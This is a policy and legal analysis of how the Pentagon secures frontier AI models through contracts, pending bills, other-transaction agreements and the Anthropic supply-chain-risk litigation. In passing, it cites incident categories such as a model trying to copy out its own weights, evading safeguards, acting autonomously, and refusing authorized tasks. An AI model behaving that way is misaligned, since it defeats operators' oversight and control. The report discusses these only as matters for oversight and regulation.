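| Methods invented for the next model | Not covered | Not covered until the Pentagon acquires that model |

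The broad reading fits the definition better. However, the definition sets only the outer limit of what the secretary may regulate, and the purpose clause and the cost test would let him require very little of Harrow outside the government deployment. Section 1513 therefore probably allows the Pentagon to impose security duties on a supplier's development environment, but does not clearly require it to.

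On either reading, the rules don't cover unreleased models, with one possible exception. If Harrow's contract entitles the Pentagon to each new model on release, the next model becomes covered on the day Harrow starts offering it, but not during the months when only Harrow has it. The possible exception arises when developers use an unreleased model to write training data for a smaller one that they sell, as they sometimes do. If Harrow had done this for the Pentagon's chatbot, the unreleased model would have been involved in the chatbot's development, and its weights might be covered as well.

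### S. 5601: reports from the largest suppliers

Even a complete framework would not show the Pentagon how well its suppliers protect their models today. On September 29, 2026, Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require the largest suppliers to describe their security and report incidents. The secretary would have to issue the necessary regulations within 180 days of enactment.

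A company must report under the bill if it meets two conditions, according to a summary of the bill's text in The Vanguard USA (2026). It must have, or be seeking, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or for services that use them. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting spending by affiliated companies, or use a model developed or controlled by a company that did.

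The result of the $100 million test may depend on whether it counts a deal's ceiling or only the money the Pentagon has committed. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with four frontier developers were worth "up to" $200 million each, but the government can order much less than the ceiling. A developer with $20 million in orders under such a deal would pass if ceilings count but not if only committed money does. Whether an OT counts as a contract also matters. Vincent refers to "deals" and The Vanguard USA to "contracts", and neither account resolves these questions. If the final text left them open, it would invite disputes about the agreements that prompted the bill.

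The senators extended the $1 billion test to companies that use another developer's model, which made it harder to avoid the rules by selling through an intermediary. A software contractor with $100 million in Pentagon AI work would have to report even if it had done no AI research. But it would not normally know how the developer vets its researchers or who can copy the weights. It would have to get this information from the developer under their private agreement, and the developer might refuse.

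A covered contractor would have to report its policies on vetting staff, insider threats, access controls, the supply chain, and protecting models and weights from theft and tampering. Vincent adds that the contractor would have to disclose who has access to the weights and to training, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. It would submit this information with every bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

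A contractor would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights. According to Vincent, it would have to report a material vulnerability in a model, or worrying conduct, within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. The Vanguard USA reports that the secretary would have seven days to pass the 72-hour notices on to the House and Senate Armed Services committees.

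S. 5601 would give the Pentagon information about the development environment that it now has no standard right to. The bill would not make anyone's weights safer by itself, because it sets no minimum level of security. A developer that lets hundreds of employees copy its weights could comply by disclosing that fact. The bill's effect would depend on whether contracting officers chose safer bidders over better or cheaper ones, and the Pentagon has few alternatives when it wants a frontier model. Banks accurately presents the bill as mainly a way to give the Pentagon "visibility". The bill also provides for guidance on reducing insider threats, but contractors would not have to follow it.

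### The Jackson amendment: guidance only

In June, Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, filed an amendment to the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill that relied on voluntary guidance alone. Under its text (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), the secretary would issue guidance on insider threats and espionage within 180 days, assess the risks within a year, and then update the guidance. He would report to Congress by July 1, 2028.

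The amendment has no spending threshold. It covers any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI for the Pentagon and has access to the systems, models or related technical information. Unlike section 1513, it expressly mentions training infrastructure and the roles within a company that need stronger security, so its guidance would directly address the threat of a malicious researcher at an AI developer. But it states that no contractor has to adopt any of the recommended measures.

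Such guidance could still be useful. Few companies know as much about foreign espionage as the government does, and the Pentagon could later copy the recommendations into the framework that section 1513 requires. But a developer that considered the advice too expensive could ignore it without penalty. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

### S. 4656: an incident clause in every frontier AI contract

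Gillibrand's earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), introduced on June 2, is mostly about how the military may use AI, but one section concerns suppliers. The bill would require a reporting clause in every new contract for a frontier model starting 30 days after enactment. The secretary would have to get the clause added to existing contracts within 90 days. According to The Vanguard USA, the notification system in S. 5601 grew out of this bill.

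S. 4656 avoids some of the drafting questions that S. 5601 raises. It has no dollar threshold, and its definition of a contract includes task orders, delivery orders and any "other agreement", which probably includes OTs. Harrow's $15 million contract would be too small for S. 5601, but S. 4656 could cover it. Coverage depends on the secretary, because a model counts as a frontier model only if he designates it as one, and the clause would bind no one if he designated none.

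The bill sets different deadlines for different incidents:

| Incident | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, including a model's attempt to copy out its own weights | 72 hours |
| A foreign adversary's attempt to get at sensitive information or systems, including through an employee | 72 hours |
| A supply chain compromise that could affect the AI supplied to the Pentagon | 72 hours |
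| Poisoned training data, or unauthorized changes to saved models, safety filters or monitoring | 72 hours |
| A material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Seriously concerning model behavior not previously disclosed to the Pentagon | 7 days |
| Any other incident for which the secretary decides that timely notice is necessary | None set in the bill |

The categories overlap. A flaw that would let an intruder copy weights is a material vulnerability, but the bill also puts credible evidence of such a flaw in the weight-theft category, so a cautious developer would report it within 72 hours.

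The clause would apply to incidents involving any model that the contractor develops, trains, tunes, hosts or provides. Only the supply chain category is limited to AI supplied to the Pentagon. If an intruder copied the weights of Harrow's next model from its training cluster, Harrow would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours, even if the cluster held no government information. Under today's clauses, Harrow would not have to report this.

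OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in July is a harder case. The clause would not have excluded it for involving an unreleased model in an internal test. The bill lists "unauthorized autonomous action" as an example of concerning behavior, so if the secretary had designated OpenAI's models, the company would probably have had seven days to report. OpenAI could have argued about when that period began, because it starts only when the contractor discovers behavior that the Pentagon's guidance specifies or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

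If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its clusters poorly may never discover a theft, and so may never have to report one. S. 4656 does not require any particular monitoring. S. 5601 would partly address this problem by making companies describe their controls in advance, so that the Pentagon could see which suppliers were unlikely to notice an intruder.

### Where the fiscal 2027 defense bill stands

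S. 5601 and S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. They will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their best chance of passing this year is as part of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for half a century, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that this year's will be one of the main vehicles for technology and national security provisions that cannot pass alone.

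The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the full House passed the bill in July. Senate Democrats objected to the level of defense spending and the conflict with Iran, and the Senate committee's version did not advance. Staff from both chambers nevertheless began to reconcile the two texts in September, Legal 500 reports. In early December, Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators might release the final package within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee has said he is unsure whether President Trump would sign a compromise.

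Congressional leaders have agreed to include in the package three measures against sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It is unclear whether the package also contains the Jackson amendment or any part of S. 5601 or S. 4656. Senators Adam Schiff and Banks also filed an amendment on collaboration against threats to AI security, but the Congressional Record shows only that it was set aside for a possible later vote.

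If negotiators included S. 5601 and the president signed the act in late December, the reporting regulations would be due around the end of June 2027. The clause in S. 4656 would have to be in existing contracts by late March. Either could bind suppliers well before the requirements of section 1513, which have no due date.

Section 803 of the House bill would limit the contract clauses that apply to commercial products. If it became law and covered hosted models, the Pentagon might be unable to add a new AI security clause to the ordinary commercial contracts it can use to buy them, unless Congress made an exception for section 1513.

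## Other-transaction agreements and the defense deals of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Pentagon ordered prototypes from four frontier developers under other-transaction agreements (OTs) instead of ordinary procurement contracts. An OT is legally binding, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* notes, but FAR and DFARS clauses do not automatically apply to it, so a developer's security duties depend mostly on what the two sides wrote into the agreement. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced further agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Almost none of the text of these deals is public. Many officials also use AI that their agency bought from a cloud company or reseller, in which case the developer may have signed nothing with the government.

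### Who may receive an OT

Two sections of title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, authorize these agreements. Section 4021 covers research, and its heading in the U.S. Code (2021) calls them "transactions other than contracts and grants". Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, matters more for AI because all four 2025 deals were for prototypes.

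The legal meaning of "prototype" is wider than the everyday one. It includes a proof of concept, a new business process, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A developer could therefore qualify by letting a logistics office try its existing chatbot.

Before signing, the Pentagon must satisfy at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project.
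- Every significant participant outside the federal government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT.

A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, one that has not recently held a defense contract under the government's full cost-accounting rules. Contractors of any size can qualify. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, lists Google's 2025 agreement as having significant nontraditional participation.

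Expensive projects need approval from more senior officials. If the Pentagon expects to spend between $100 million and $500 million on a project, counting options, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that an OT is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the finding must come from a more senior official, and the congressional defense committees must get 30 days' notice. Neither finding has to address how well the developer protects its models.

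Congress did not change this in the fiscal 2026 defense act, which contains section 1513. The act amended section 4022 only to change "Undersecretary" to "Under Secretary", according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*.

### Why the standard clauses do not apply automatically

A DFARS clause usually binds a company because the regulations require a contracting officer to put it in a procurement contract. An other-transaction agreement is not a procurement contract, so that requirement does not apply.

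Section 4022 makes few terms mandatory. An OT that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the participants' records. The rule exempts a company that has not given any government body audit access under another agreement in the past year, and officials can waive the rule if they notify Congress first. Congress also specified that federal procurement ethics rules apply to these agreements, but it included no equivalent provision on cybersecurity.

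A developer with an OT therefore does not have to report an intrusion to the Pentagon within 72 hours or implement the 110 controls of NIST SP 800-171 unless its agreement contains DFARS 252.204-7012 or a similar clause. Officials have a reason to include such a clause, though its wording is negotiable. Under the federal regulation on controlled unclassified information (CUI), agencies should, where feasible, agree on handling rules with an outside company before sharing CUI with it.

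Congress encouraged this freedom in 2017, when it told the secretary of defense to establish a preference for OTs in science, technology and prototyping programs, where he considers them appropriate. Negotiators can use the freedom to weaken security duties, for example by dropping the reporting deadline, or to strengthen them by adding a duty to guard unreleased weights, which none of the standard safeguarding clauses contains.

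### Where a security duty could enter

Suppose Harrow, the hypothetical developer, wants an OT to build a planning assistant for the Pentagon. The Pentagon can first impose a security duty in the solicitation, which invites proposals. It could ask every bidder to explain who can copy its weights, and give better-protected bidders a higher score. This is easy to ask for at this stage because Harrow still has rivals. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did this in 2025, although HigherGov lists all four awards as competed.

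The parties then negotiate the articles of the agreement. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, written for a program that applies AI to science, illustrate the format. Each sample combines a funding agreement, a negotiated appendix of milestones or technical objectives, and a choice between two versions of the patent terms and two of the data terms. The samples have no separate security appendix, though the funding agreement could contain security terms. A Pentagon negotiator who wanted a security appendix would have to settle which copies of Harrow's model it covers, how quickly Harrow must report a theft, who may inspect its servers, and whether the duty continues after the project ends.

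The Pentagon can also require security through milestones, by holding back money until the developer passes a test. It might pay Harrow $500,000 only after outside testers have tried and failed to copy the weights from the prototype's servers. This gives the Pentagon better evidence than a written promise does, but Harrow could relax its controls after the payment unless an article of the agreement required it to maintain them. The 2025 agreements were for a "fixed amount", so a developer that accepted extra security work would probably bear the cost unless it had negotiated a higher price.

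If Harrow wants to put the assistant on a classified network, it has less room to bargain. The clearance rules apply to access to classified information, so choosing an OT does not remove them. The Pentagon can also refuse to connect a system that fails its security review, without showing that Harrow broke any promise. This gives the Pentagon strong leverage over the government deployment but no similar leverage over Harrow's training cluster, which never needs to connect to the Pentagon's network.

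### From prototype to production without a new competition

The last opportunity comes when a prototype works and the Pentagon wants to keep using it. Under section 4022, the Pentagon can give the same company a follow-on production award without a new competition if it originally chose the company competitively and the company completed the prototype successfully. This applies even if the Pentagon didn't mention production in the original solicitation.

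The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists an example from outside AI, a contract worth up to $96 million for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. The Navy awarded it without competition under a DFARS exception for production that follows an OT prototype.

The form of the follow-on award affects security more than its size does. If the Pentagon uses an ordinary procurement contract, as in the Booz Allen case, the standard security clauses apply under their usual rules. If it uses another OT, the parties negotiate security terms again. Harrow could therefore supply the same assistant from the same servers with a 72-hour reporting duty under a procurement contract but no such duty under an OT.

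For a follow-on award above $100 million, a senior official must determine in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the congressional defense committees. The official would not have to describe the developer's security.

Bargaining power is harder to predict at this stage. By the time the prototype succeeds, Pentagon staff may rely on it, and the Pentagon may not want to start again with a competitor. But Harrow would want a much larger and longer award, and might accept duties that it had refused for the prototype. The Pentagon could improve its position by announcing in the original solicitation that production would require, for example, a limit on how many employees can copy the weights.

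An OT can also let the Pentagon give the prototype to another contractor as government-furnished equipment. If the prototype included the weights, Harrow would want that contractor to have security duties too.

### Would new DFARS rules under section 1513 bind an OT holder?

Section 1513 allows the Pentagon to include holders of other-transaction agreements in its AI security framework, but a new DFARS clause would bind them only if their agreements incorporated it.

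Negotiators could copy the clause into each new OT, by choice or on the secretary's orders. An agreement could also adopt the DFARS security clauses "as amended from time to time", so that later changes would apply without another negotiation. Few developers would like this, since they would be accepting rules not yet written.

Developers can also negotiate the opposite, terms that do not change with later rules. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's agreement for classified work refers to surveillance and autonomous weapons laws as they stood at signing, so that later changes cannot loosen the limits on how the military uses its models. A security article drafted the same way would hold a developer to the old standard even after the Pentagon adopted a stricter one.

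The Pentagon would need the developer's consent to add a duty to an OT already in force, unless the agreement lets it make changes alone. It could press for consent by declining to order more work. But the four 2025 agreements are due to end by mid-July 2027, according to the available award records, and section 1513 sets no date for supplier requirements. The requirements may come too late for these agreements and matter mainly for the ones that replace them.

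### The four awards of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The office called them contracts, as did many press reports and Google's own announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). But the formal notices identify all four as prototype OTs.

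| Developer | Company that signed | Announced | Ceiling | Committed at award | End date in award records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | June 15, 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |
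| xAI (probably) | AIQ Phase LLC | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |

The June 16 notice lists OpenAI's award as an other-transaction (OT) agreement. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* confirms the same for Google's and Anthropic's awards, and Anthropic also describes its award as a two-year prototype OT.

The evidence for xAI is less direct because the July notice does not mention it. The notice lists a third award, on identical terms, to AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. CDAO named xAI as a recipient on the same day, and *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that xAI had announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. xAI therefore very likely signed through AIQ Phase, but this is an inference.

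Which company signs an agreement can affect what its security terms cover. Anthropic PBC, which signed for Anthropic, is the developer itself, while OpenAI and Google signed through companies set up for government business. If a security article binds only "the performer", it might not cover clusters or weights that belong to another company in the same group. A careful negotiator would extend the article to affiliates or ask the company that controls the weights to sign as well. Whether the Pentagon did either is unknown.

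The Pentagon committed slightly less than $8 million in total, about 1 percent of the combined $800 million ceiling. It would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised every option, which was not guaranteed, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. When OpenAI received its award, Breaking Defense (2025) had already noted the gap between the $200 million headline figure and the sum committed.

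Nine months later, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last modified on March 31, 2026, still lists about $2 million committed to OpenAI and a potential value of $1,999,999, far below the announced $200 million. On this agreement alone, OpenAI could therefore meet the $100 million test in S. 5601 under the official $200 million figure but not under the official $1,999,999 figure.

These sums gave the Pentagon little financial leverage at the start. OpenAI reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025, so the Pentagon's initial commitment to the company was about 0.02 percent of a year's sales. A developer would be unlikely to rebuild the security of its training clusters for that amount. It might do more to win a large production award or to improve its reputation. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, big corporate customers often treat sensitive government work as a sign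 that a supplier is trustworthy.

Sources also differ on how long the agreements last. The notices give an estimated completion date of July 2026, about a year after the awards. The HigherGov entries *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase show two-year terms, as of August 2025. OpenAI's agreement originally ran until June 15, 2026, but the Pentagon later extended it by a year. It is unclear whether any of the four agreements has led to a production award.

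According to the public notices, each company would develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". Anthropic added that it would fine-tune prototypes on Defense Department data, which could make the security of the tuned weights important to the Pentagon as well as to Anthropic. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that in September 2025 she asked the Pentagon for the full scope of xAI's work and how its contract differed from the others. None of the announcements or notices mentions a duty to protect weights, but short public notices would not normally list every article of an agreement.

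### Agreements for classified networks

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, and published some of the terms the next day. It deploys its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. It runs and updates its own safety filters, and its cleared engineers and researchers support the system. OpenAI also quoted clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and expanded the surveillance language in early March. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use the service.

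These terms mainly concern what the military may do with the models, but some also affect security. Because deployment is cloud-only, an enemy who captured a drone would not find OpenAI's weights on it. Control over the filters also lets OpenAI notice some kinds of misuse. The published clauses do not cover who may copy the weights, how soon OpenAI must report a theft, or how it must protect its training clusters. The full agreement may cover these.

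The Pentagon also struck a deal with xAI to run its Grok chatbot on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Google confirmed that it had a classified contract but gave no details. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* mentions language in Google's contract on its safety settings and filters "at the government's request", and describes it as similar to the OpenAI and xAI deals. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to keep full control of its filters, and outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without seeing the contracts. Control of the filters matters for sabotage as well as misuse, because anyone who can change a model's filters can also weaken them.

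The Pentagon's eight agreements of May 1 include ones with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now runs xAI's Grok models. None is with Anthropic, which has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use. Vincent reports that the companies agreed to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". It is unclear whether the agreements are OTs, procurement contracts or something else, and whether OpenAI's replaced or extended its February agreement.

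| Security question | 2025 prototype OTs | OpenAI, February 2026 | Eight companies, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Prototype OT | Unknown; OpenAI calls it a contract | Unknown |
| Where the model runs | Unknown | Cloud only | Classified networks |
| Who controls the safety filters | Unknown | OpenAI, by its own account | Unknown |
| Staff with clearances | Unknown | Engineers and safety researchers | Unknown |
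| Protection of weights from theft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deadline for reporting a theft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Security of training clusters and unreleased models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearance rules apply even if the agreements add no security duties, but those rules do not cover the items in the last three rows of the table for the developer's other copies and clusters.

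The May group also includes companies best known for hosting other firms' software. If Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft runs a developer's model under its own agreement, the Pentagon may have negotiated that copy's security with the host rather than the developer.

### Cloud companies and resellers

Models already reach defense users in this indirect way. Microsoft's Azure cloud had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level before OpenAI won its own award in June 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Anthropic has supplied Claude through Palantir and AWS. Combatant commands could also choose among commercial models in an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*.

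The developer's security duties then depend on its private agreement with the cloud company, which the two can change without involving the government. LexisNexis reports that OpenAI revised its agreement with Microsoft so that rival clouds could sell OpenAI's models to national security customers, and then formed a partnership with AWS for government sales. If each host keeps its own copy of the weights, every new partnership adds a place from which they could be stolen.

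Civilian agencies can also buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. Within weeks, it announced that all three branches of government could get Claude for $1 and that Google was offering a discounted Gemini package. xAI later offered Grok for $0.42 per agency.

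GSA presented these as agreements with the developers, but agencies sometimes order through resellers. Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* invites agencies to buy Google's package through Carahsoft, which calls itself the "Master Government Aggregator" for its suppliers. To find out who owes the government a security duty, one would need to read the schedule contract, the agency's order and the reseller's agreement with Google.

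Suppose a reseller holds the schedule contract for Harrow's chatbot, and GSA adds a clause requiring the contract holder to protect model weights and report their theft within 72 hours. The reseller never holds the weights, so it could comply only by getting Harrow to promise the same protection and early notice of any theft. If the clause had a flow-down requirement, the reseller would have to obtain that promise or stop selling the chatbot. Without that requirement, a theft from Harrow could put the reseller in breach even though Harrow had broken no promise.

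Even with a flow-down, the government would normally have to enforce the clause against the reseller, because it has no contract with Harrow. GSA could avoid this by making Harrow sign the security terms directly. But if Harrow charges only $1 per agency, withdrawing the offer might cost it less than changing how it protects its weights.

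## What happens when a developer breaks or refuses contract terms

The government has several remedies when a developer breaks a security clause it has accepted. Refusing to accept a clause is not a breach, and the government usually responds by buying from someone else. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further when Anthropic refused new terms on how the military could use its model Claude, and the courts are still deciding how much of that response was lawful.

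### Remedies for a breach

Suppose the Pentagon learns that Harrow, the hypothetical developer with a $15 million chatbot contract, never set up the monitoring that NIST SP 800-171 requires for its support desk. Under an ordinary procurement contract, the contracting officer would probably start by asking Harrow to fix the problem. A formal cure notice normally gives a contractor at least ten days to do so before the government can terminate for default. CMMC's rules also let a contractor with a few less serious gaps hold conditional status for up to 180 days while it closes them.

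If Harrow did nothing, the officer could withhold money. In a June 2022 memorandum, the Pentagon told contracting officers that a contractor may be in material breach if it has no plan to implement NIST SP 800-171 or makes no progress on one. Possible responses listed in the memorandum were withholding progress payments, declining further options and terminating the contract. A chatbot subscription may have no progress payments, but the Pentagon can refuse to pay for a service that does not meet the contract's terms.

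If the government terminates a contract for default, it can charge the contractor the extra cost of a replacement. It can also end most procurement contracts for its own convenience, without alleging any breach, if it pays for the work already done.

A suspended company normally cannot receive new federal contracts while an investigation or legal case continues. Debarment has the same effect and usually lasts up to three years. Both apply across the executive branch, so Harrow could also lose its civilian sales after a serious failure on the Pentagon's chatbot. Officials are supposed to use these powers to protect the government rather than to punish, and a company that has repaired its systems and replaced the responsible managers can often avoid them.

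The False Claims Act can cost a contractor more than the contract was worth. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, or a false statement material to one, can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which gives employees who know about a security gap a reason to report it.

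In March 2025 the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. According to the Justice Department, in January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It had also used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host met the FedRAMP Moderate standard or an equivalent. The ILC Dover settlement of November 2026 included a similar allegation.

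In these cases, the government must prove that the company made a false statement, but not that anyone stole anything. If Harrow honestly reported a poor score and the Pentagon bought the chatbot anyway, Harrow would not have defrauded it. The standard clauses also do not require Harrow to say anything about the cluster that trains its next model, so it has no occasion to lie about that. S. 5601, the Senate reporting bill, would change this for the largest suppliers, because a knowingly false certificate about their controls could lead to a False Claims Act case.

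If a court decided that a year of Harrow's service had been worthless to the Pentagon, Harrow could owe $45 million, equal to 5 percent of its revenue, before penalties. Courts often find smaller losses, and companies usually settle for less.

### Which remedies carry over to an OT

Under an other-transaction agreement (OT), corrective action and termination depend mostly on what the parties negotiated. Harrow's agreement might allow 30 days to fix a security failure and let the Pentagon stop work in the meantime. Without such terms, the Pentagon could still claim damages for breach, but it could not rely on the standard clause that lets it end a procurement contract for convenience. The Pentagon can withhold payment more easily if the agreement ties payment to milestones.

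The two most severe remedies depend less on the agreement's wording. Officials can consider serious misconduct under an OT when they decide whether a company is responsible enough to receive procurement contracts. The False Claims Act covers requests for federal money "under a contract or otherwise", so Harrow could be liable if it lied to obtain a milestone payment. But if the OT doesn't require security measures or statements about security, there is little Harrow could breach or misstate on security that would trigger either remedy.

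### What a Pentagon award is worth to a developer

Anthropic's 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In May 2026 the company said its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was above $47 billion. At that rate, the award was worth at most about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

The award was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the Pentagon made it. A month later, in August 2025, Anthropic said its run rate had passed $5 billion, which makes the same $100 million about 2 percent. A security clause that was barely worth accepting in 2025 could therefore have stopped being worth accepting within a year, even with the same wording. These percentages also overstate the Pentagon's financial leverage, since it committed only about $2 million at the outset.

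However, the sum leaves out the prestige of a Pentagon award and many other benefits of defense work. For example, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, as well as approval to handle the most sensitive unclassified government data in the cloud. A competitor without these would need time to catch up. Defense contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government, and the award does not include this revenue.

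### The terms that Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work allowed more than the commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

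In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

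On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

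### The designations and the court cases

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Anthropic received formal notices on March 4. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the notices relied on two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. That same morning, the Pentagon's lead negotiator sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude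 from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one for each statute. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that they had exceeded their authority under section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The section does not authorize a ban at other agencies, or a ban on Anthropic's dealings with defense contractors when those dealings are unrelated to such systems.

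In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection has some force if the supplier can interfere with a model in use. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could, and the government had largely abandoned its argument that it could.

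The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic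 as supply chain risk*.

| Measure against Anthropic | Basis | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies must stop using Claude | Presidential directive | Unlawful (Lin, August) |
| Defense contractors may not do any business with Anthropic | Hegseth's announcement | Unlawful (Lin, August) |
| Exclusion from purchases for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Unlawful (Lin, August) |
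| Exclusion from Defense Department work, including contractors' | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, September) |

The last measure is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. It does not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude, or contractors from using it for unrelated work.

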